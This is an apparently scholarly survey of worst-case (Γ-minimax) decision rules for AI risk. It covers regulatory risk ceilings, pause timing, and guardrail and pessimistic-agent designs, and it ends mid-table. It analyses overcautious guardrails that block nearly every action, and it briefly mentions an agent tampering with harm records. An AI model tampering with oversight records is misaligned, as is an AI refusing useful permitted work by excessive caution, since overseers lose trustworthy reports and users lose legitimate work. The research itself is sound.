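The regulator in these models can guarantee something even if the firm learns nothing, but a guarantee is harder to give when nobody knows how well safety research works. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan, examines a regulator who wants to promise that the monthly hazard of an irreversible loss of control will stay below a ceiling. The regulator also wants to promise that no stage of AI development will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a foreign rival has no time to overtake.

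In this model, the set contains every value for the productivity of safety research at or above some lower bound. The regulator knows everything else, including how dangerous each level of capability would be without safety research.

The hazard at any moment is

(hazard from operating the current model + hazard from advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each addition of about 0.69 to S halves the hazard of the current model and of all later ones.

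The numerical scenario uses the AI Futures Project's figures of 18 months at full speed and a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. The conflict between the promises follows in five steps:

1. With no safety knowledge, just operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, equivalent to a 94 percent chance of catastrophe within a month. That is about 57 times the ceiling.
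2. Cutting the hazard by a factor of 57 takes about 5.8 halvings.
3. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes and uses all available compute, each halving takes 2.9 months. All of them together take about 17.2 months.
4. The deadline allows 30 months, made up of the original 18 and the 12 months of delay.
5. The time needed is inversely proportional to productivity, so it exceeds 30 months if productivity is below 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the assumed value.

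| Productivity of safety research (assumed value = 1) | Minimum time to meet the ceiling | Within 30 months? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 months | Yes |
| 0.75 | 23 months | Yes |
| 0.5 | 34 months | No |
| 0.25 | 69 months | No |

These minimum times already assume that all compute goes to safety research throughout, so changing the order of the work or adding pauses can't shorten them. They grow without limit as the productivity of safety research approaches zero. A regulator who can't exclude the possibility that safety research is nearly useless therefore can't guarantee both promises under any rule.

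The assumed productivity comes from the group's guess that regulation could cut the risk to about 40 percent. The model represents this as a 12-month pause at the start, during which ordinary safety research removes 64 percent of all later hazard. At 0.57 of that productivity, a year of the same research would remove about 45 percent. So before making both promises, the regulator would need evidence that a year of ordinary safety research nearly halves the danger of models that don't exist yet, and nobody has measured such an effect.

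### Learning first, then replaying development

Productivity of at least 0.57 is necessary for both promises but not sufficient, because the developer also needs compute to advance capability. Gan's paper therefore proposes a policy that does keep both promises at a slightly higher productivity:

- For the first 12 months, all compute goes to safety research and capability stands still.
- Development then follows the original 18-month schedule, a year late. Compute has quadrupled in the meantime, and the same capability research that would have taken half of it now takes an eighth. Safety research gets the other seven-eighths.

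This policy, which the paper calls learn-then-replay, works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. At 0.69, it leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, whereas full speed carries a 75 percent risk at the assumed productivity and a higher one at 0.69. Between 0.57 and 0.69, the paper neither finds a policy that provides both guarantees nor rules one out.

Customers receive no service from the models for 30 months. Over five years they lose only 13 percent of the value of AI services, because growth in compute makes the later years worth much more than the early ones. Over the first two years they lose all of it, which would be hard for a company to survive and for a government to impose.

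Better evidence about productivity would reduce what customers lose under the policy. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the assumed value, 7.5 months of initial learning would be enough, and customers would lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value. But this version would leave an 8 percent risk at the assumed productivity, compared with 2 percent under the full version.

The ceiling alone guarantees much less. Three companies that stayed exactly at it for 30 months would create a 77 percent risk of catastrophe, slightly higher than the risk from development at full speed. The risks under learn-then-replay are low because it does so much safety research early that the hazard is below the ceiling most of the time.

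### Fixing the risk or fixing the dates

If a regulator caps risk, the length of the delay depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. The regulator could instead fix how companies divide their compute, which would make the dates certain but let the risk vary. One such rule sets minimum shares for safety research and for customers, leaving only 7.7 percent of compute for capability research.

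The table compares this rule with a ceiling under which companies slow down just enough to comply and move the freed compute to safety research. In every row, the model rescales the underlying danger so that full-speed development carries a 75 percent risk.

| Productivity of safety research | Delay under the ceiling | Risk under the ceiling | Delay with fixed shares | Risk with fixed shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
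| 1 | 12 months | 65% | 12 months | 16% |
| 0.5 | 25 months | 82% | 12 months | 40% |
| 0.25 | 52 months | 95% | 12 months | 60% |
| 0 | No finish date | – | 12 months | 80% |

With weak safety research, the ceiling raises the total risk above 75 percent, because a lower hazard over many more months can add up to more danger. This result depends partly on the rescaling. If the underlying danger stays fixed while productivity halves, full speed carries a 94 percent risk, and the ceiling reduces it to 88 percent with a delay of about 33 months.

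Learn-then-replay meets the same ceiling and leaves only a 2 percent risk at the assumed productivity, so the poor results under the ceiling in the table come from companies putting off safety research until they are forced to slow down. With fixed shares, the risk could be anywhere from 16 to 80 percent. Fixed shares suit a regulator who is sure that a longer delay would be disastrous. A regulator who could tolerate a long delay has more reason to choose a ceiling, as long as it comes with early safety research.

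### When to pause

An extra month of pause reduces the danger still to come but prolongs exposure to the current model. Its net benefit, measured in cumulative hazard, is

mA − w

where m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of keeping the current model in operation. At the start of the scenario this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. It falls over time and turns negative shortly before month 16, when the current model is already very dangerous and little development remains for new knowledge to protect.

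In the main scenario, a 12-month pause is therefore best at the very beginning. If companies move their capability-research compute to safety research during the pause, the risk falls from 75 to 15 percent. Bostrom's advice to pause later assumes that safety research becomes much more productive. In this model, an immediate pause is best even if that productivity triples over the period. A substantially later pause is better only if half of the early knowledge also stops being useful as capability rises. The best time to start is then month 9.2, which leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause.

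In that last case, a ceiling on the monthly hazard restricts when the pause can start. With a ceiling of 0.15 a month, only pauses that begin between months 13.5 and 15.8 stay within it. Earlier pauses don't produce enough lasting knowledge to protect the final models, and later ones begin after the hazard has passed the ceiling. No 12-month pause of this kind stays within the scenario's own ceiling of 0.0492.

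### Which numbers are judgements

The AI Futures Project's figures, including the year of permissible delay, are all judgements. Gan's paper adds its own assumptions, such as compute that doubles every six months. Changing some of these shifts the productivity that the two promises require:

| Change to the scenario | No policy works below | Learn-then-replay works from |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.69 |
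| Full-speed development takes 36 months | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Full-speed risk is 5, 10 or 25%, with the ceiling lowered to match | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Safety research becomes three times as productive | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Half of early safety knowledge becomes useless | 0.49 | 1.07 |

The 75 percent figure is probably the most controversial input, but it does not affect these bounds if the ceiling falls in proportion. A regulator who believed the risk was lower but kept the original ceiling would be making a much weaker promise. The last row is more troubling because learn-then-replay fails there even at the assumed productivity. Whether safety methods developed on today's models will work on much stronger ones therefore matters at least as much as how quickly researchers develop them.

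The year of permissible delay is also a simplification. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) replaces it with a rival country that starts six months behind and makes most of its early progress by learning from the leader. If the leader halts, the rival needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to copy as the gap closes. If the rival races regardless, a monthly risk ceiling in the leading country lowers that country's own risk but raises the world's.

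An agreement to pause together would avoid this, but Gan finds that it becomes harder to sustain over time. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the less time a country that secretly resumed development would need to reach the frontier. A country a year from catching up when the pause began would be less than six months away after two years. In the main example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These time limits are not worst-case guarantees, because the model assumes that the rival's path and both countries' payoffs are known.

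## AI systems that act on the worst admissible model

An AI system could apply the Γ-minimax rule to its own actions, using a set of models of the world as the admissible set, to decide when an action is too risky. Researchers have proposed a guardrail that blocks an agent's actions, an agent that plans pessimistically and asks a human for help, and an agent that learns with credal sets. All three can become too cautious to be useful.

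### A guardrail that looks for the most worrying plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) separates the agent that proposes actions from a guardrail that can block them. The guardrail has a list of theories about the world, a prior probability for each, and the data so far. Each theory gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. The designers can define harm as any event, not only a catastrophe.

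They compare the theories to a committee whose members all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A vote fails if the right member is in a worried minority, whereas the highest estimate on the committee can't be lower than the right member's. Since real theories are not equally plausible, the guardrail first drops the least plausible ones:

1. Rank the theories by posterior probability, meaning their probability given the data.
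2. Keep a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. (This α is unrelated to Hurwicz's.)
3. Block the action if any remaining theory puts the probability of harm above a threshold C.

Suppose C is 5 percent and there are four theories:

| Theory | Posterior | Fraction of the running total | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
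| First | 60% | 100% | 0.1% |
| Second | 30% | 33% | 0.5% |
| Third | 8% | 8.2% | 3% |
| Fourth | 2% | 2% | 40% |

With α at 0.05, the guardrail drops the fourth theory and allows the action, because the highest remaining estimate is 3 percent. With α at 0.01, it keeps the fourth theory and blocks the action. An ordinary Bayesian guardrail would allow the action, because the average over all four theories is 1.25 percent.

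The main theorem applies when α is less than δp, where p is the prior probability of the true theory. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the guardrail's estimate is at least the true probability of harm for every action at every time. The data need not be independent, but the true theory must be on the list with a positive prior, and the guardrail must be able to compute the posteriors.

These conditions can require a very small α. If the true theory has a prior of one in a thousand and the designers accept a 5 percent chance that the bound fails, α must be below 0.00005. A theory with only 1/20,000 of the total posterior probability can then block an action.

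### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features, each present or absent, and its average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list. If a single reward exceeds a set level, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the agent's goal conflicts with safety. There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at the start, and each episode lasts at most 25 pulls.

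Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with α close to 0 blocked almost every action. Explosions were rare, but so were rewards, even when C was fairly high. With α close to 1, the guardrail seldom blocked anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories, but sometimes it had both more explosions and less reward.

The near-total refusal follows from the theorem's conditions. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 5 percent chance of failure again requires an α below about 0.00005, and all 1,024 theories are in the set at the start. One of these theories counts every feature, which gives a typical arm, with five features, an average reward of 5. The machine explodes when the reward exceeds about 4.1, so the guardrail puts the probability of an explosion at about 80 percent before the agent has pulled an arm.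 If the guardrail blocks every arm, the agent never collects the data that could rule this theory out.

Even a guardrail given the true theory still allowed many explosions when C was 10 percent, because risks accumulate over an episode. If each of the 25 pulls carried a 10 percent risk, the machine would explode in 93 percent of episodes.

A small α has one advantage over averaging. Suppose one theory predicts actual harm and another predicts only recorded harm. As long as the recording works, both theories fit the data equally well. If both stay in the set, the guardrail can block an agent's first attempt to tamper with the records, provided that tampering itself counts as harm.

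### Later versions of the guardrail

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using "Scientist AI", a system that makes predictions but has no goals of its own, as a guardrail. It would flag an action if the estimated probability of harm passed a threshold, or if the action would plausibly be harmful under at least one reasonable interpretation of the safety goals. The second test applies worst-case reasoning to the meaning of those goals.

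Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, compare the risk of acting with the risk of abstaining. Their guardrail withholds an output if it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)) where p is the probability of harm, by more than a set amount. This rule makes sense when doing nothing is also dangerous, but it can give odd results for small risks. Raising a risk from one in a billion to one in a million adds 6.9 to the log-odds, while going from 10 to 20 percent adds only 0.8.

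The 2026 predictor approximates a single Bayesian posterior, so it averages over theories and no longer searches for the worst one. Its safety theorem addresses the danger that training might produce a predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way. The theorem does not cover mistakes caused by too little data, which were the original reason for searching for a worrying theory. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the predictor with other, partly independent controls.

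### An agent that asks a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, build the worst case into the agent's planning. The agent has a list of world models with prior probabilities, a similar list of models of its mentor's behaviour, and a stream of rewards. The mentor can be a human or a policy already known to be safe. At each step:

1. The agent keeps its most probable world models until their combined posterior exceeds β, for example 95 percent.
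2. It finds the plan whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest.
3. It draws one world model and one mentor model at random from its posteriors, and works out what the mentor would earn. If that beats the plan's worst case by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also chooses if every plan has a worst case of zero.

If the true world and the mentor's true policy are on the lists, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls towards zero. The safety theorem concerns any event that has never happened before, provided that a computer could detect it within certain limits of time and memory. The probability that the agent never causes such an event for the first time is at least

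1 − (1 − β)/(cw)

where w is the prior probability of the true world model. The constant c comes from a second model, identical to the true one until the event happens, after which rewards are zero forever. Its prior probability is c times w.

Until the event happens, both models predict the same observations, so no data can make the second less probable relative to the first. If β is high enough, the second model stays in the set, and any plan that causes the event at the next step has a worst case of zero. The agent therefore chooses a different plan or asks the mentor. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it, which addresses the problem of dangers missing from a baseline.

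The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is one in a thousand and c is one in a hundred, limiting the chance of failure to 5 percent requires a β of 99.99995 percent. If the mentor first acts alone for long enough to raise the probability of the true model to one half, a β of 99.975 percent is enough.

This protection has several costs:

- The theorem covers welcome events as well as bad ones. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid causing an unprecedented disaster may also leave the first cure for a disease to its mentor.
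- The mentor has to be safe, because nothing in the theorem stops the mentor from causing the event.
- The agent is practical to compute only when its list of models is very simple.
- The performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to match its mentor.

The agent can do better than its mentor in at least a toy case. If heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives one half, a mentor who chooses by tossing a fair coin averages 0.75, and the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter also expect the agent to do modestly better than a human mentor, since people often miss patterns that the evidence makes 99 percent certain, but they haven't proved it.

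Asking for help works only if the mentor's behaviour can be learned. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general a learner either keeps asking forever or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable mistake. When the mentor's policy comes from a learnable class, their algorithm asks less and less often and still avoids catastrophe almost as well as the mentor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) calculates the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe by multiplying the chances at each step, so a 99.9 percent chance per step leaves only a 37 percent chance over 1,000 steps.

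*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) uses a pessimistic imitation of a trusted person to restrain a reward-seeking agent. An ordinary Bayesian imitator allows strange actions that it can't confidently rule out. The pessimistic version follows the principle "Don't do anything I might never do", so the agent must be free to refuse to act.

### Learning with credal sets

Both designs assume that the list includes a complete and correct model of the world, which is hard to believe when the world contains the AI system itself and others like it. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy helped to develop, weakens this assumption by letting a hypothesis be a credal set, which describes some regularities and leaves everything else open.

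*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) applies this idea to an agent that repeatedly chooses among arms. Each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every arm. On each round, the outcome's distribution can be any member of the chosen arm's set and can depend on the whole history. In one example, a computer controls a city's traffic lights. The average number of leisure trips is fixed but unknown, while the split between the beach and the cinema changes unpredictably. The computer can learn this average but has to prepare for the worst split.

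Kosoy's regret over N rounds is

N × (the best reward per round that any arm guarantees) − (the lowest expected total reward to which Nature can hold the agent)

Elsewhere, regret compares an action with the best action under the same distribution. Here the standard is lower, because the agent only has to match the reward it could have guaranteed had it known the credal sets. If the sets contained every distribution, no arm could guarantee more than the lowest possible reward, so an agent would have no regret however poorly it performed.

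The algorithm keeps the hypotheses that fit the data and acts on the one with the highest guaranteed reward. It pulls the best arm under that hypothesis until the results narrow the list, then chooses again. It is optimistic in choosing a hypothesis, but assumes the worst case that hypothesis allows. Its regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, N, so the average regret per round approaches zero. If the hypotheses are far enough apart, regret grows only with the logarithm of N.

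These bounds require credal sets defined by equations, such as one that fixes the total number of trips. Kosoy found that simple problems in which each hypothesis is an inequality on the expected reward often have poor bounds. This limitation matters for AI safety because the evidence there usually supports inequalities such as "the risk is at most 5 percent".

### The arm that never gets another chance

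Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small infra-Bayesian agent. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent records what its original plan would have earned in them, so that its later choices agree with that plan. In the earlier alarm example, such an agent would deploy even after an alarm.

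In one experiment, an agent repeatedly chooses between two arms. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile mechanism sets new probabilities at every step. The agent always takes the second arm, which guarantees an average payoff of at least 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the first.

The agent would not switch even if the first arm kept giving higher rewards. If the true probabilities were 0.7 and 0.4 throughout, its total reward over 1,000 pulls would be about 400 instead of 700. Aryal and colleagues consider staying correct, because the mechanism could make the first arm look attractive and then lower its reward as soon as the agent switched. Without an assumption linking one step to the next, past rewards are not evidence about future ones.

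The experiment's comparison with Bayesian agents is weak. Those agents were certain of one extreme pair of probabilities, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm.

The agent does learn in their "trap bandit". One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, the arms differ only in how often they pay. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also occasionally loses 1,000, which the experiment counts as a catastrophe. The agent has an ordinary prior over which arm pays more, but no prior over whether the world is risky. The table compares this agent with Bayesian agents that always take the arm with the highest expected reward.

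| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, it learned which arm gave more reward and then avoided it. Its median regret there was 39.6, the loss from pulling the worse arm 99 times at 0.4 a pull, and about 100 times the Bayesian's.

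### How large the set can be

All three designs can refuse a useful action because of a single theory, so the number of theories matters less than whether each useful action has a bad outcome under at least one of them. Suppose a useful new action would be disastrous under one theory and safe under every other. Nobody has tried the action, so the first theory fits all the data, and it has 0.1 percent of the posterior probability.

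| Design | When the theory stops mattering | What happens until then |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail | α is above 0.001 | The guardrail blocks the action |
| Pessimistic agent | β is below 99.9% | The agent does something else or asks its mentor |
| Infra-Bayesian agent | The designers exclude the theory or give it a probability | The agent takes the option with the best guarantee |

Limiting the guardrail's chance of failure to 5 percent requires α to be below 0.05 times the prior of the true theory. An α above 0.001 can meet this requirement only if that prior is above 2 percent. Few theories on a long list could have a prior that high, so the designers would usually have to choose between the guarantee and the action.

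An infra-Bayesian agent ignores the figure of 0.1 percent if its designers treat the theory as a matter of ambiguity. The regrets in the trap bandit imply that each pull of the trapped arm had a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000, an average loss of 10. Since the better arm yields only 0.4 more per pull, it is worth pulling at the start only if the probability of a risky world is below 4 percent. If the designers could justify an upper limit below 4 percent, the agent would pull that arm. Without any limit, the agent acted as if the probability could be 100 percent.

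The pessimistic agent handles a large set of models best. Cohen and Hutter prove that, at any β below 100 percent, there are only finitely many times when it has no plan with a positive worst case, as long as true rewards never fall to zero. Its mentor can also try a new action. If nothing bad happens, that refutes the model that predicted disaster, and the agent can take the action from then on. But if the model is true, the mentor's attempt causes the disaster.

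## Whether it is rational to choose by the worst admissible probability

A regulator who pauses an AI system because of the upper end of the range for the probability of catastrophe may have to defend that choice to people who lose by it. The standard account of rational choice is Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, in which a rational person acts as if every event had a single probability. Savage thought the theory's axioms bind people only if they still want to follow them on reflection. Much of the dispute about Γ-minimax is over what people want after such reflection.

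### Ellsberg's three-colour urn

Mogensen borrows the urn example from Ellsberg, who originally used it to challenge Savage's theory. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. Each bet below pays $100 if the ball drawn has one of the named colours.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Lowest expected value, any mix possible | Lowest expected value, 20 to 40 black balls |
|---|---|---|---|
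| Red | 1/3 | $33 | $33 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | $0 | $22 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | $33 | $56 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | $67 | $67 |

Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". The first preference requires black to have a probability below 1/3. Yellow adds the same probability to both bets in the second pair, so the second preference requires black to have a probability above 1/3. No single prior fits both preferences, but Γ-minimax produces both in either column of the table.

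These choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, under which people should ignore any event in which two options pay the same. If the ball is yellow, both bets in the first pair pay nothing and both bets in the second pay $100. Changing that common payment should therefore not reverse the preference between red and black, but for many people it does, because it also changes which bet has known odds.

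Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, describes the behaviour as deliberate and orderly, and says that many reasonable people do not wish to conform to Savage's postulates in such cases. That is evidence against requiring a single prior from everyone. It is weaker evidence for Γ-minimax, because Ellsberg proposed a milder rule. In the *Abstract of Risk, Ambiguity, and The Savage Axioms*, the decision maker takes a weighted average of an option's expected payoff under their best estimate and its lowest expected payoff, giving the best estimate more weight the more they trust it. If the best estimate in the original deployment example is 0.5 percent, deploying has an expected loss of −5 under that estimate and 40 in the worst case. This person would deploy if the weight on the best estimate was above 8/9.

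### What the axioms require

Gilboa and Schmeidler work with acts that give, in each state, a lottery with known odds. Two acts can then be mixed state by state, much as a fair coin can decide between two bets. Their 1989 theorem puts five conditions on a person's preferences:

1. Weak order: the person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive.
2. Certainty independence: a preference for one act over another survives when the person mixes both, in the same proportions, with an act that gives the same result in every state.
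3. Continuity: if f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other mixture is worse.
4. Monotonicity: an act that does at least as well as another in every state is at least as good overall.
5. Uncertainty aversion: if two acts are equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as either.

A person satisfies all five conditions exactly when there is a utility function and a closed, convex set of priors such that the person ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over the set. Unless the person is indifferent between all acts, their preferences determine the set uniquely.

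The classical independence axiom is stronger than certainty independence because it allows mixing with any act. Suppose the urn has 20 to 40 black balls, so that a bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth $22 under the worst prior. A fair coin toss between the two bets wins a third of the time however many balls are black, so it is worth $33. Under classical independence, the toss would be worth the same as a bet on yellow, because replacing black with the equally valued yellow leaves a toss between yellow and yellow. Uncertainty aversion allows the person to value the toss more because it hedges. Mixing with a constant act can't hedge, because that act has the same value under every prior. Gilboa and Schmeidler also think people can picture a mixture with a constant act more easily, and so are less likely to reverse a preference because of one.

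Certainty independence is a stronger assumption than it looks, because it doesn't let preferences depend on the size of the stakes. Mixing two acts with a constant act worth zero shrinks all their gains and losses in proportion, and the axiom requires the preference between them to stay the same. Multiplier preferences and Hill's confidence-based rule both violate it. Someone who thinks that ambiguity about human survival deserves more caution than ambiguity about a website failure has a reason to reject the axiom. If they reject it, the theorem gives them no reason to use Γ-minimax.

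Continuity is also a substantive assumption when one of the outcomes is extinction. If a person prefers a successful deployment to a pause, and a pause to extinction, the axiom requires them to give up the pause for a gamble between success and extinction when the known chance of extinction is small enough. Anyone who refuses every such gamble violates the axiom.

### Inferred sets and evidential sets

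The set of priors in the theorem is whatever set fits a person's choices. A regulator's admissible set is supposed to come from evidence, and the five axioms don't require the two sets to be the same.

A Bayesian who reads evidence for a range of 0.2 to 5 percent and settles on 0.5 percent satisfies every axiom, with a set containing only that prior. Someone who uses Hurwicz's rule can satisfy them too. Suppose the evidence supports 0.2 to 1.1 percent, and a regulator gives the worst case a weight of three quarters and the best case a quarter. Because the example has only two states, the regulator's scores equal the worst-case scores over a range of 0.425 to 0.875 percent. The regulator therefore satisfies the axioms and deploys, since the top of that range is below the break-even probability of 1 percent. A colleague who applies Γ-minimax to the evidential range also satisfies the axioms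 but pauses, since 1.1 percent is above break-even.

The theorem supports choosing by the worst case over the evidence only if the set a person acts on should be the whole set that the evidence allows. Gilboa and Schmeidler assume this without proving it when they interpret the set statistically, as the possible distributions in a decision problem. The assumption has some appeal, because someone who ignores the top of the range should be able to say why. But the regulator who uses Hurwicz's rule doesn't ignore any evidence and is only less averse to ambiguity, and the theorem doesn't determine how averse anyone should be.

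### Harsanyi's flight to Chicago

The economist John Harsanyi criticized the maximin principle in a 1975 critique of John Rawls's theory of justice. He imagined a New Yorker with two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, a bad job and a fatal crash, so it requires the New Yorker to stay however safe flying is, and it would also forbid anyone from ever crossing a street.

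Unlike Wald's rule, Γ-minimax favors flying if the evidence limits the probability of a crash to a low enough range. Suppose the range is from one in ten million to one in a million, and death is 10,000 times as bad as the better job is good. The New Yorker should then fly, because the break-even probability is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the top of the range. Harsanyi's example is therefore a decisive objection to Wald's rule but not to Γ-minimax.

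Part of Harsanyi's objection still applies to Γ-minimax. He thought it irrational to let a disaster settle a choice no matter how improbable one believes it to be. Γ-minimax similarly lets the highest admissible probability settle the choice, even if that probability is very implausible. If the New Yorker could exclude only crash probabilities above one in 1,000, the rule would keep them at home. Airlines' long safety records make this unlikely for flying, but the reply to Harsanyi is much weaker for AI catastrophes because there is no such record to lower the top of the range.

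### Sunk costs and unwanted information

Another objection accepts that Ellsberg's choices are common but denies that they are rational. In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue that anyone who defends these choices must also defend behaviour that most economists would call absurd. In an earlier version, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), they borrow a test of rationality from Gilboa and Schmeidler: a choice is rational if the person doesn't regret it after someone explains the analysis without adding new information. People who judge an event less likely than one of its own special cases usually fail this test, because they are embarrassed once they see the error. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that people who make Ellsberg's choices should be embarrassed too, but that the reason becomes clear only in decisions with several steps.

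Their main example uses an urn like Ellsberg's, in which a third of the balls are red and the rest are black and yellow in any mix. A person can first pay a fee to receive 10 if the ball drawn is yellow. The person then learns whether it is yellow and, if it isn't, bets on red or black for a prize of 10.

| Plan | Lowest expected value | With a fee of 3 | With a fee of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't pay, bet on red | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
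| Don't pay, bet on black | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay, bet on red | 3.33 minus the fee | 0.33 | −0.67 |
| Pay, bet on black | 6.67 minus the fee | 3.67 | 2.67 |

The best plan is to pay and bet on black if the fee is 3, but to keep the money and bet on red if it is 4. If the ball turns out not to be yellow, the remaining bets are the same in both cases, and the fee has already been paid or avoided. Someone who sticks to the plan still bets on black in the first case and red in the second, which is the sunk-cost fallacy.

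The person could instead reconsider after learning that the ball isn't yellow. If they update every prior, the probability of red is at least 1/3 while the probability of black could be zero, so they bet on red. Because they have already paid 3, they have followed a plan that was worth 0.33 at the start, when they could have had 3.33 for free. In another version of the example, a person who doesn't foresee this change of mind pays a small fee and ends up with a bet they could have had free. A person who does foresee it may refuse to learn the colour, much as the developer in the alarm example would pay not to see a test result.

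Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that a theory of choice can fully have at most two of three things: freedom to take any attitude to ambiguity, choices that depend only on what can still happen, and plans that people later want to carry out. Savage's theory gives up the first to keep the other two. The person who bets on black because of a fee already spent gives up the second, and the person who changes their mind gives up the third. Siniscalchi agrees that it is irrational to pay for a bet that was available for free, but attributes this to a lack of foresight.

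On this account, a person who refuses information does so to avoid the change of plan that would follow it. If they could bind themselves to a plan, learning the colour could never hurt, because they could commit to one that doesn't depend on it. Siniscalchi compares the mistake of calling this "information aversion" to saying that someone likes risk because they prefer an even chance of 10 or nothing to a certain 2, when the gamble also has a higher average.

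People who reconsider their preferences and keep them have passed the embarrassment test, and Siniscalchi thinks any embarrassment that remains is felt by Al-Najjar and Weinstein, not by those people. The coin-toss experiment by Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang offers a little support, since among subjects without a binding toss, the preference for known odds did not weaken after they heard both sides of the argument.

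This defence works better for a private bettor than for a regulator. A bettor may treat dislike of ambiguity as a taste, like dislike of risk, but a regulator imposes the consequences of its choice on other people and needs a reason they could accept. A regulator has one advantage over the bettor, because a law can bind it to a plan before the test results arrive. But that plan may require something as unattractive as deploying after an alarm.

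Al-Najjar and Weinstein also explain why sensible people might make Ellsberg's choices by mistake. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet with hidden odds may have rigged them, so it makes sense to be wary. People carry this habit into experiments where nobody can tamper with the urn. A regulator who depends on a developer's own tests is closer to the ordinary case, because the developer may choose which tests to run or publish. Wariness is then reasonable, but it doesn't require Γ-minimax, since a Bayesian who thinks about the developer's incentives would also trust favourable results less.

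### Whether precaution is coherent

People who support a pause on AI often appeal to the precautionary principle, which says roughly that avoiding catastrophe should sometimes come first even if taking the risk might bring large benefits. The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that the principle is incoherent once someone states it exactly. In Peterson's first version, an act that is less likely to end in catastrophe is better, and two acts that are equally likely to do so are equally good. Peterson proved that this conflicts with three other conditions taken together:

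- The decision maker can rank all acts from best to worst.
- An act that dominates another is better.
- Other things being equal, making a bad outcome less likely improves an act (the covariance condition).

Peterson's second theorem shows that a weaker principle also raises a problem for anyone who accepts that some change in the chance of catastrophe can balance some change in the chances of lesser outcomes. This principle applies only when two catastrophes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and one is sufficiently more likely than the other.

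Thomas Boyer-Kassem objected in 2017 that the proofs don't cover the cases the principle is meant for. Under deep uncertainty, people can't say which of two events is more likely. They may also be unable to measure a catastrophe and an ordinary benefit on one scale, which Peterson's balancing condition assumes they can do. Peterson sketched an extension to incommensurable outcomes, but Boyer-Kassem doubted that anyone could carry it out.

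Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, drops the assumption that the decision maker can rank all the options, and assumes only that they find at least one option in any list acceptable. Events need not all be comparable in likelihood either, because one event counts as at least as likely as another only if it is at least as probable under every distribution in a set. Even with these weaker assumptions, Stewart's Theorem 1 shows that the covariance condition is enough by itself to contradict the first version of the principle.

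The proof needs two catastrophes, one in which humanity survives but permanently loses control to AI, and a worse one, extinction. Suppose a system might have one of two flaws, and two deployment plans differ in what each flaw would cause.

| | No flaw | First flaw (2 to 3%) | Second flaw (0.5 to 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
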